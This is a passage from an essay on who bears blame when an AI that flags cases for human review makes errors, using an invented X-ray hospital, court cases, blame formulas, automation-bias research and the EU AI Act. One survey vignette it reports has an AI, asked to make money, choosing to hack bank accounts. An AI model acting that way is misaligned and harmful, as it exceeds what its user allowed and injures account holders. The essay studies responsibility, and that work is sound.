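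Lawyers have disagreed about such cases. Puppe describes a switchman who diverts a train from one track to another when a landslide has buried both. She sees no reason to hold him responsible for the passengers' deaths. But the prevailing German view in 1980 counted his act as a cause, because it determined exactly where the crash happened.

If Sartorio and Puppe are right, the attribution rule is only half right about Ben, because the AI caused the error but the designers of the flagging rule didn't. Even the AI's having caused it may not justify blaming the people who trained the network, since a dozen doctors also missed the shadow.

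### Blame for not asking

The designers might still deserve blame for building a system that didn't flag the case. Graham (2018), in *Sartorio on Omissions and Responsibility for Outcomes*, examines two cases that distinguish this blame from blame for the outcome. A witness sees someone robbing and beating a man, and out of fear and laziness doesn't call the police. His phone works in one version, but in the other the lines are down and he doesn't know it. The usual verdict is that he is responsible in both versions for not trying to call, but is responsible for the failure to call the police only in the version where the phone works.

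Graham suggests that people are never morally responsible for outcomes. In his view, to be blameworthy is to deserve resentment or indignation. The victim has as much reason to resent the witness when the phone lines are down as when they work, so whether the phone works doesn't affect how much blame the witness deserves. If Graham is right, designers who carelessly set a bad threshold deserve as much blame over Ben as over Carla, whom a doctor would have diagnosed correctly. They deserve the same blame even over a patient whom the network happened to get right.

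Equal resentment doesn't quite prove this, because the victim might resent the witness for leaving him without help in one case and only for not caring in the other.

English courts separate the omission from the outcome, much as the usual verdict does. On New Year's Day 1966, three night-watchmen arrived at a London hospital, vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. According to Wiss-Carline (2026), the casualty officer refused to examine them and sent them home. One of them, Mr Barnett, died. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*, the court found the hospital negligent but rejected his widow's claim, because he would have died even if it had admitted him.

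The result is different when the missed step would have worked. In *Schembri v Marshall* (2020), a general practitioner admitted negligently failing to send a woman to hospital the day before she died of a blood clot in the lung. The trial judge found that a prompt referral would have saved her, so the doctor was liable for her death.

### Raised risks and lost chances

The court in *Barnett* was confident about what would have happened, but often a court can say only that the careful act might have prevented the harm.

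In a well-known German case from 1957, a truck driver overtook a drunk cyclist with a gap of only about 75 centimetres, and the cyclist died under the truck's trailer. The Federal Court of Justice refused to hold the driver responsible for the death because the cyclist might well have swerved and died even if the driver had left a proper gap. This approach requires near-certainty that proper care would have prevented the result, and gives the accused the benefit of any doubt, according to a teaching sheet from the University of Tübingen (2025). Critics think it acquits too many people because such doubt is often impossible to rule out.

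The legal scholar Claus Roxin replied in 1962 that the driver should be responsible for a fatal accident if the narrow gap made it more likely than a proper gap would have. The drawback is that a court may convict someone of causing a death that would have happened anyway.

Even the requirement that proper care would have prevented the harm leaves room for choice, because there is usually more than one way to be careful. *Negligence and responsibility in German Road Traffic Law* describes a man who drives to work with a broken indicator and has an accident. He would have avoided it by taking the tram, but not by repairing the indicator or borrowing his wife's car. In another case, a drunk driver keeping to the speed limit killed a motorcyclist, and argued that he couldn't have stopped in time even if sober. The court convicted him, comparing him with a drunk driver going slowly enough for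 his condition rather than a sober one at the same speed.

Civil courts can also treat the lost chance itself as the harm. The ordinary English rule instead makes the defendant liable for all of the harm or none of it. LawTeacher's *Causation Lecture* notes that if there is a 55% chance that the defendant's negligence caused the harm, the defendant is liable for all of it. Suppose a hospital negligently leaves 100 X-rays unflagged, and a doctor would have had a 40% chance of finding the pneumonia in each. She would have found about 40 cases, but under the ordinary rule the hospital owes nothing, whereas it would have to pay for all 100 if her chance had been 80%.

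Under a lost-chance rule, each patient would receive 40% or 80% of full compensation. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court accepted such a rule for medical negligence in 2008. Britain's House of Lords had rejected one in 2005, in *Gregg v Scott*, where a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%.

It is debatable whether Ben lost a chance. When the system sent him home, the best estimate might have been that a doctor would find pneumonia in eight out of ten images like his. Now that a dozen doctors have missed it, the chance that a doctor would have found his looks close to zero. Roxin's test raises the same difficulty, because whether the failure to flag raised the risk depends on when we assess it, before or after learning what the doctors would have seen.

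### Judging the decision by what was knowable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assess the risk beforehand. They start with a probability distribution, Pr, over the ways the world might be and how each act would turn out. For an act a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, they define

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

db(a, φ) = the largest db(a, a′, φ) over all alternatives a′

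The first line measures how much more likely a makes the bad outcome. The second applies the discount for cost described earlier, where c is the expected cost of an act (in effort, time or danger, for instance) and N is a number greater than the cost of any available act. The last line gives the degree of blameworthiness of a for φ.

Suppose that, for images like Ben's, the probability of error is 10% if the system leaves them unflagged and 4% if it flags them. Flagging costs 2 units more than not flagging, and N is 10. Then:

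- δ = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06
- discount = (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.8
- degree of blameworthiness = 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048

If flagging is the only alternative, the degree of blameworthiness for not flagging is 0.048. The degree is the same for Ben, Carla and a healthy patient whom the system correctly sent home, as long as their images looked alike beforehand. Flagging would have a degree of zero because it makes an error less likely.

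The formula does give people zero blameworthiness for skipping a step they knew was useless. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's probability of dying from 1 to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth. Similarly, if the designers had good evidence that doctors did no better than the network on images like Ben's, δ would be zero.

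The designers' beliefs aren't decisive, because Pr need not be their own estimate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the accompanying literature, which warned of danger to patients with a certain heart condition. A patient with that condition dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. Designers who never tested how well doctors read unflagged images could likewise be judged by the probabilities they would have had if they had run those tests.

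A harder problem is that other people's expected failures reduce a person's blame. If the reviewers are so rushed that flagging would only lower the error rate from 10% to 9%, the degree of blameworthiness for not flagging falls from 0.048 to 0.008. Similarly, when fishermen together destroy a fish stock, each has little blame if he justifiably expected the others to overfish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest also assessing the group as if it were a single agent that could have saved the stock. For flagging, another solution would be to follow *Wright* and use the 4% error rate that careful reviewers would achieve instead of 9%.

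### Whether luck should count

People are subject to *moral luck* when they deserve more or less blame because of something they couldn't control. The designers chose the threshold, but they couldn't control whether a particular patient's shadow would be too faint for a doctor to see. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure therefore removes this kind of luck from the verdict on the designers' decision.

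It also shows how far the attribution rule goes beyond the reasoning behind it. Suppose the system leaves 1,000 images like Ben's unflagged. At the rates above, it makes 100 errors, and flagging the images would have led to 40. Before any discount for cost, the blameworthiness of the 1,000 decisions adds up to 60, the net number of errors that flagging would have prevented. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule makes the AI and the designers responsible for all 100. Their standard, that an AI should always consider the benefit of asking a person, can justify criticising the failure to ask about Ben. But it justifies the same criticism in the 900 cases that the system diagnosed correctly, so it gives no special reason to hold anyone responsible for the error in Ben's diagnosis.

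Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with intention and actual causation. Whether an act caused the harm can depend on luck, so luck can still affect moral responsibility in their account.

Legal liability also depends partly on luck. If Mr Barnett had swallowed less arsenic, the same refusal to examine him could have made the hospital liable for his death. In Puppe's account of German criminal law, someone who doesn't try a rescue that he wrongly thinks possible can be guilty only of an attempted crime. Letting luck matter makes sense in compensation cases, because the payment is supposed to make up for a loss that the defendant caused. It is harder to justify in deciding how much blame or punishment somebody deserves.

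The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a role for luck in how people judge themselves. He described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander could feel, and we would think less of him if he didn't. The example shows that people have a special connection to the harm they cause, but it doesn't show that bad luck makes anyone more blameworthy, because the driver isn't to blame.

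Some of the inclination to blame people for bad luck may also come from hindsight bias. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robots' errors, lists it among the biases that shape how people assign blame. Hindsight bias could explain why we blame the designers more when a patient goes untreated than when the same threshold does no harm, but not why we might blame them more for Carla than for Ben, since both went home with untreated pneumonia.

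## The reviewer: responsibility for the cases that were flagged

David's X-ray scored 0.35, so the system flagged it for his doctor and gave its own answer, "normal". She agreed, and would have reached the same answer on her own, so David's pneumonia went untreated. Under Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule, she is responsible. But they also describe inevitable errors as "beyond the decision-making capabilities of both human and AI agents". If neither could have diagnosed David correctly, it is odd to hold his doctor responsible for the missed diagnosis.

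### Ought implies can

Philosophers sum up the difficulty in the slogan "ought implies can", which they usually credit to Immanuel Kant. A person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. If David's doctor had no duty to find a shadow she couldn't see, she doesn't deserve blame for missing it.

The voting case in the previous section doesn't support the rule. Jones seems responsible for his vote even though he couldn't have voted differently, but the chip in his brain played no part in how he voted. The doctor, however, made her error only because she couldn't see the shadow.

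It helps more to separate what the reviewer would have done from what she could have done. A doctor who signs reports without opening the images makes the same errors with or without the AI, so her errors all count as inevitable, even though she could easily have avoided many of them. Anna's doctor, who mistook the pneumonia for an old scar, is a less clear case. She had the skill to get it right, so "ought implies can" doesn't excuse her, but competent doctors have lapses too.

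Flagged inevitable errors therefore include both blameworthy and blameless ones, but the rule treats them all alike. The simplest way to defend the rule is to read "responsible" as role responsibility. The flagged image was the doctor's job, so she has to explain the decision and help put it right, whether or not she deserves blame. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) draw a similar distinction between an operator's duties and what her actions contributed to the outcome.

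Qi, Schölkopf and Jin probably didn't mean this. They write that the human "is not blameworthy" for the avoidable errors, which suggests that they think she is blameworthy for the flagged inevitable ones. This reading also fits the rest of the rule badly. The AI's task is to decide unflagged images, but the designers' task was only to build a good flagging rule, and they may have done that well even though it let Ben's image through.

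### Flagged cases are harder than average

A flagging rule based on confidence sends the doctor the images that the network finds difficult. Many of these are difficult for people too, because the shadow is faint or the image is blurred. Her error rate will then look worse than it would if she read everything. The invented hospital from earlier sections shows how much worse:

| Who decides | Images | Errors | Error rate |
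|---|---|---|---|
| Network, on unflagged images | 800 | 25 | 3% |
| Doctor, on flagged images | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Network, if it had decided the flagged images | 200 | 35 | 17.5% |
| Doctor, if she had read every image alone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

On the same 200 images, the doctor errs on 25% and the network on 17.5%. A manager who looked only at the first two rows would think the doctor was eight times as likely to err as the network. The network's lower error rate on these images is a reason to reconsider the thresholds before criticising the doctor.

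Flagged cases aren't always hard for people. A system that has learned to defer flags cases where the reviewer is likely to do better than the model, and she may find some of those easy. A network's confidence can also be a poor guide to difficulty. In the pneumonia study, the small network flagged only 2 of the 85 images involved in the inevitable errors.

The hospital could test whether a doctor is competent by giving the same flagged images to several of her colleagues. If nine out of ten of them also miss David's pneumonia, her missing it is very weak evidence that she is incompetent.

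### What a reviewer needs before blame is fair

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions under which a person overseeing an AI can reduce its risks. She must be able to influence the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions, and have intentions that fit the role. They hold that the first three are together sufficient for moral responsibility. So an organisation that wants its reviewers to be responsible for errors has to give them much of what they need to prevent those errors.

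For a doctor reviewing flagged X-rays, that means:

- enough time to study each image, and working conditions in which she can concentrate
- information about the patient and about the kinds of image on which the network is unreliable
- the skill to read the images that the system flags
- the authority to overrule the network

The reviewer's authority has to be real. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A doctor is in a similar position if she is free to disagree with the network but her department ignores her when she does. Sterz and colleagues also point out that some oversight jobs are so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Someone in such a job lacks the necessary self-control through no fault of her own.

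David's doctor may have had ample time and authority, but she didn't know enough, because nothing she could see in the image suggested pneumonia.

A reviewer who has what she needs must still take reasonable care. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, discusses a formula that American courts use for this, named after the judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if she skips a precaution for which

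B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second look at a flagged image takes £10 of a doctor's time and cuts the probability of missing pneumonia by 1 percentage point, and that a missed case costs £5,000. P × L is £50, which is more than the £10 burden, so it would be negligent not to look again. But if the hospital allows her 90 seconds per image and patients are queuing, looking again delays somebody else's diagnosis. The burden could easily exceed £50, in which case she would no longer be negligent, although the hospital might be for setting that pace.

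Sometimes no amount of effort would let a reviewer check the AI reliably. Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI because it detects patterns humans can't see, and then asks doctors to check its answers. The burden of checking is effectively infinite. In Htin's view, a regulator who requires people to do what they can't reliably do is in effect requiring them to breach their duty.

### When the reviewer follows wrong advice

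Elena's doctor would have diagnosed pneumonia but changed her mind when she saw the network's "normal". This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot during a simulated fire, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. People in a fire have little time to think, so this result may not apply well to doctors.

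Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, is closer. Where the AI was mostly wrong, seeing its predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, so at least 12 of every 100 answers they gave were errors they would not have made without those predictions.

When many trained people make the same mistake under the same conditions, the mistake is weak evidence that any one of them was careless and better evidence that something is wrong with what they see on the screen. Elena's doctor might have less of an excuse if the hospital had warned the doctor about automation bias and such warnings worked. It isn't clear that they do, since telling people that a model had deferred had mixed results.

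People also become less alert when they watch a machine that rarely fails for long periods. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. A reviewer of flagged cases should have less trouble staying alert, because she is deciding cases, not just monitoring a machine. She could still lose concentration if almost every flagged image turns out to be normal.

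### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

Htin applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, but public attention focused on the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver could have watched the road, so some of that blame seems fair. Htin objects that the company had designed a job in which a driver was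 likely to stop paying attention.

Under the attribution rule, each extra flag makes the doctor responsible for an error she may be unable to prevent, so flagging can create a moral crumple zone even if nobody intends it. Designers could improve their own record by flagging more cases, whether or not this helped any patients.

The usual reply is that liability makes people careful. If doctors were never liable for flagged images, more of them might sign reports without looking at the images. Htin accepts that liability is a useful incentive and prefers negligence to strict liability, which would make a party pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, a doctor who takes reasonable care is not liable, so she still has a reason to be careful.

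Htin also draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Opening the file takes the doctor almost no effort, so she should be liable if she doesn't. But the hospital, not the doctor, can hire a colleague to share the work. Liability for an error that neither care nor skill could have prevented wouldn't make her more careful, though it might put her off the job.

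### Measuring what the reviewer contributes

Douer and Meyer propose a way to calculate how much of a system's output comes from the person alone. They use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision that is "yes" with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The human's responsibility for the final decision Z is then

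Resp(Z) = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

Y stands for everything the machine has measured, concluded and chosen. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the final decision once we know Y, and Douer and Meyer attribute that uncertainty to the person.

Suppose the doctor sees the network's answer on every flagged image. The answer is "pneumonia" half the time, and she agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever answer it is. Half of the final decisions are then "pneumonia", so H(Z) = 1. Given the network's answer, there is still a 10% chance that she will overrule it. The entropy of a 90–10 split is 0.47, so her responsibility is 0.47. If she agreed 99% of the time, it would be 0.08, and if she always agreed, it would be 0.

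The score measures how much influence the doctor has, regardless of whether that influence is good. A doctor who ignored the network and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who studied every image carefully and always reached the same answer as an excellent network would score 0. The score is also an average over many cases, so we can't use it to decide whether Anna's doctor is to blame for her misdiagnosis.

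It is more useful for checking whether a reviewer has a real role. Douer and Meyer applied it to autonomous weapons, which governments often promise to keep under human control. They found that the human's share was often low even when people had major functions in the system.

### The dairy control room

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator believes the alert and flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk.

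Each container runs empty 4.8 times a day on average, so about 99.97% of alerts are correct. The operators thought they could tell by themselves whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is still a 99.775% probability that the container is empty. The operator can flush it anyway or climb a ladder to check. A needless check delays production, at a cost of 750 shekels, and flushing a full container costs 5,040. The expected costs are:

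- checking: 0.99775 × 750 = about 748 shekels
- flushing: 0.00225 × 5,040 = about 11 shekels

The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. An operator who does so adds nothing to the system's decision, so their measured responsibility is zero.

Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier but was out of the room. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the incident had little responsibility. The other four, including the supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him fully or almost fully responsible. Several of them thought he should have called the shift supervisor.

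That sounds reasonable for this one alert, but the factory gets about 144 alerts a day. Once a month, a false alert costs it 5,040 shekels, so calling somebody about every alert would save only about 1.3 shekels per call. A call makes sense only if the operator has a reason to be suspicious, and in the story he apparently didn't know when the supervisor had filled the container.

In another incident, the operator suspected a false alert, climbed up to check and found that the alert was correct. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay. Htin describes social workers who can also be blamed for either choice. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for the discrimination if they follow an algorithm that discriminates.

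Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers from one factory are only anecdotal. They report a similar pattern in their laboratory work, where people attributed more responsibility to somebody else than to themselves in the same situation. Douer and Meyer (2019) found in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that participants judged their own contribution quite accurately.

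A reviewer of flagged X-rays should have a larger role than the dairy operator. The system flags an image because its answer is unreliable, so a reviewer who always accepted that answer would add little.

### Whom people blame

Larger experiments suggest that working with an AI can increase the blame a person gets. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but they weren't told which member was at fault. The human's teammate was an AI in some versions and another person in others. Participants then rated the human's responsibility from 0 to 100.

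Participants assigned the human more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points and was typically about 10. It also appeared when participants imagined being the human themselves. In the fourth study, they gave themselves 56 points when they worked with an AI and 45 when they worked with a person. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and all the cases were hypothetical.

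Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, got a result that seems to point the other way. In their story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. A second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

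| What the AI decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The method | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

The two sets of results are compatible if people mostly blame whoever they think made the harmful choice. In the loan story, nobody knew who had made the choice, and participants may have assumed that the human was in charge. In the hacking story, participants blamed the AI when it chose the crime.

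People don't judge humans and AIs by quite the same standard, though. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both had performed the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause but didn't change how they judged the AI. If the same holds for flagging, people may judge a reviewer more gently when they also hear about the designers.

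Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, studied a role closer to the reviewer's, asking 300 adults about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, the AI only organised documents and the human reviewer did the rest. In another, the AI made a recommendation that the reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. Across these versions, the reviewer's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

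The middle version resembles a flagged case in which the reviewer sees the AI's answer. Participants still held the reviewer more responsible than the AI. Liu and Li changed the AI's role and the reviewer's authority together, so their results don't show which mattered more. But participants seemed to excuse a reviewer with little real authority, which is consistent with Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

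### Mock jurors

Public opinion has practical consequences in countries where juries decide malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share who sided against the radiologist depended on what they heard about the AI:

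| What participants heard | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

David's doctor agreed with the AI's wrong "normal" (the second row), and Anna's doctor overruled its correct "pneumonia" (the fourth row). Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule treats the two doctors alike, because each would have made the same mistake alone. The jurors would probably be harsher on Anna's doctor.

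The jurors' view has some merit, because Anna's doctor had a correct answer in front of her, which made the error easier to avoid. How much easier depends on how often the network is right when its output is "pneumonia". Suppose an AI marks 100 scans as abnormal and only 20 of them show a bleed. A good radiologist has to overrule it 80 times and will occasionally overrule it wrongly. A jury sees only the scan that was misread, and it already knows where the bleed is. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once an abnormality has been pointed out, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

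In a follow-up published in March 2026, the researchers kept the radiologist's mistake the same and changed only how many times she read the scan. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly marked a brain scan as abnormal and that the radiologist had found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

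The first of her two readings is close to a human-only baseline for that scan. It shows she would have missed the bleed without the AI, which makes the error inevitable by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's definition. Jurors were more lenient when they had this evidence, but they may have been crediting her for the extra effort.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found that agreement with an AI protects doctors in Germany too, where experts appointed by the court have more influence than they do in the United States. Their 2,808 participants were American and German adults and 248 German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted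 or rejected its advice. American participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI recommended it | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors gained 0.42 points when the AI supported the dose they gave, whichever dose it was, slightly more than the 0.29 points they gained by giving the standard dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the German physicians likewise thought it more reasonable to accept its advice than to reject it.

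These results complicate the argument that liability makes reviewers careful. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to study the image, but also a reason to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because they risk too much if they disagree and are wrong. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. A reviewer who gives in to this pressure adds little to the AI's decision and may repeat its mistakes.

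### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* is addressed mainly to the companies that provide such systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

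- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely

The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision, but for certain kinds of remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't settle who is liable when oversight fails.

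None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU law already regulates. A system for reading X-rays would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

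Article 14 covers much of the information and authority a reviewer needs, but it is weaker on her working conditions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the provision's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. A provider can warn doctors that they may trust the network too much, but the hospital decides how many flagged images each doctor must read in an hour.

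## The designers: when a good flagging rule still produces avoidable errors

Few organisations can afford to have a person check every case, so the designers of a flagging rule have to leave some cases to the AI, which will get some of them wrong. Under Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule for dividing responsibility, the designers share responsibility with the AI for every avoidable error, however well they designed the flagging rule.

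### The cheapest threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an AI should hand a decision to a person. Suppose the AI's answer is right with probability p, a review costs R and a wrong decision costs E. The expected costs are:

- leave unflagged: (1 − p) × E
- flag: R

Flagging is cheaper when R is less than (1 − p) × E, which is the same as

p < 1 − R / E

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, so the AI should decide a case by itself if it is 90% likely to be right. In 1,000 such cases it will make about 100 errors, which cost as much as 400 reviews. Flagging all 1,000 cases would take 1,000 reviews. If the reviewer would have got every case right, all 100 errors are avoidable, even though the designers made no mistake.

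This derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju build the assumption into their data, where the correct answer is whatever people actually decided. Doctors do make mistakes, though. The loss that Leitão and colleagues give for learning to defer charges each flagged case for the human's errors as well as a fixed penalty for using her time. If the reviewer errs with probability q, the cost of flagging becomes R + q × E, and the rule becomes

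p < 1 − q − R / E

With q at 10%, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. If the AI is 70% likely to be right in each of 100 cases, leaving them unflagged leads to 30 errors, which count as much as 120 reviews. Flagging them takes 100 reviews and still leaves 10 errors, equivalent to 140 reviews in total, so the AI should decide these cases.

The right value for q is the reviewer's error rate on cases like the one being decided, which may be harder than average. In the invented hospital from earlier sections, the doctor got 25% of flagged images wrong. With the same 4:1 costs, that error rate would lower the threshold to 50%. Confidence in a yes-or-no answer never drops below 50%, so the system would flag nothing.

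Suppose the reviewer and the AI are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the AI flagged all 1,000 cases, the reviewer would avoid 90 of its 100 errors but make 90 new ones, so 1,000 reviews would leave the number of errors unchanged. Under the rule for assigning responsibility, the designers are still responsible for the 90 avoidable errors, and for the 10 the reviewer would also have made, because the AI flagged none of them.

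### Whether Carla's X-ray should have gone to a doctor

The 4:1 ratio is only an illustration, and it treats all errors as equally serious. A missed pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so the two thresholds in the X-ray system should reflect that difference.

Carla's image scored 0.06. If the score is accurate, 6 in 100 patients with such images have pneumonia. If doctors would find 80% of these cases and raise no false alarms, flagging 100 such images would catch about five cases (4.8 on average). Flagging is therefore worthwhile if preventing one missed case is worth more than about 21 reviews.

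In the previous section's example, looking at an image cost £10 and missing a pneumonia cost £5,000, 500 times as much. With those costs, the designers should have set the lower threshold at about 0.0025 instead of 0.2. The rule would then have flagged Carla's X-ray and sent most images to a doctor. When errors are this costly, a rule that flags nearly everything may be the right one. A company checking small card payments loses far less from each error, so such a rule may not suit it.

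### What happens if designers flag everything

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases and its AI's confidence is accurate. The AI is 99% likely to be right on 500 of them, 90% on 300, 70% on 120 and 55% on 80. The reviewer errs on 10% of the cases she reviews, and an error again costs as much as four reviews.

| Flag cases below | Cases flagged | Errors by the AI | Errors by the reviewer | Total errors | Total cost, in reviews |
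|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 107 | 0 | 107 | 428 |
| 65% | 80 | 71 | 8 | 79 | 396 |
| 75% | 200 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 420 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 720 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,400 |

The 65% threshold is the cheapest, but under the attribution rule it leaves the AI and the designers responsible for 71 errors. Flagging everything would leave them responsible for none, but the organisation would make 21 more errors at more than three times the cost. Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% adds 300 reviews and makes the reviewer responsible for 30 more errors, without changing the total number of errors.

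Qi, Schölkopf and Jin discount blame when a system saves effort, but this doesn't solve the problem because the discount applies to the system's overall blameworthiness, not to individual errors. It is also a multiplier greater than zero, so it can reduce blame but never remove it.

The table makes over-flagging look better than it is because it treats the reviewer as equally accurate however many cases she gets. If she has eight hours, she can spend six minutes on each of 80 cases but only 29 seconds on each of 1,000. If her error rate rose from 10% to just 11%, the organisation would do worse than if it had left everything to the AI.

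Flagging everything may also make her less attentive. With the 65% threshold, the AI's answer is wrong in 45% of the cases she sees, so she has good reason to look closely. If the system flags every case, the AI's answer is wrong in about 11% of them, and a reviewer who can see those answers may get used to agreeing. Htin worries about a similar job, watching a machine that rarely fails.

### Calibration

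The optimal threshold is useful only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its actual accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an AI overstates its accuracy by a constant amount μ, it behaves as if the threshold were lower by μ. For example, an AI that is overconfident by 10 percentage points reports 75% when its real chance of being right is 65%. It therefore decides some cases it should have flagged, and the designers may not notice the problem.

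Something like this may have happened in the pneumonia study. If Qi, Schölkopf and Jin used the standard test set of 624 images, the small network decided at most 622 of them and got 156 wrong, or about 25%. A calibrated network with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 should get fewer than 20% of its unflagged images wrong. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin blame overconfidence, but very loose thresholds could also explain the result.

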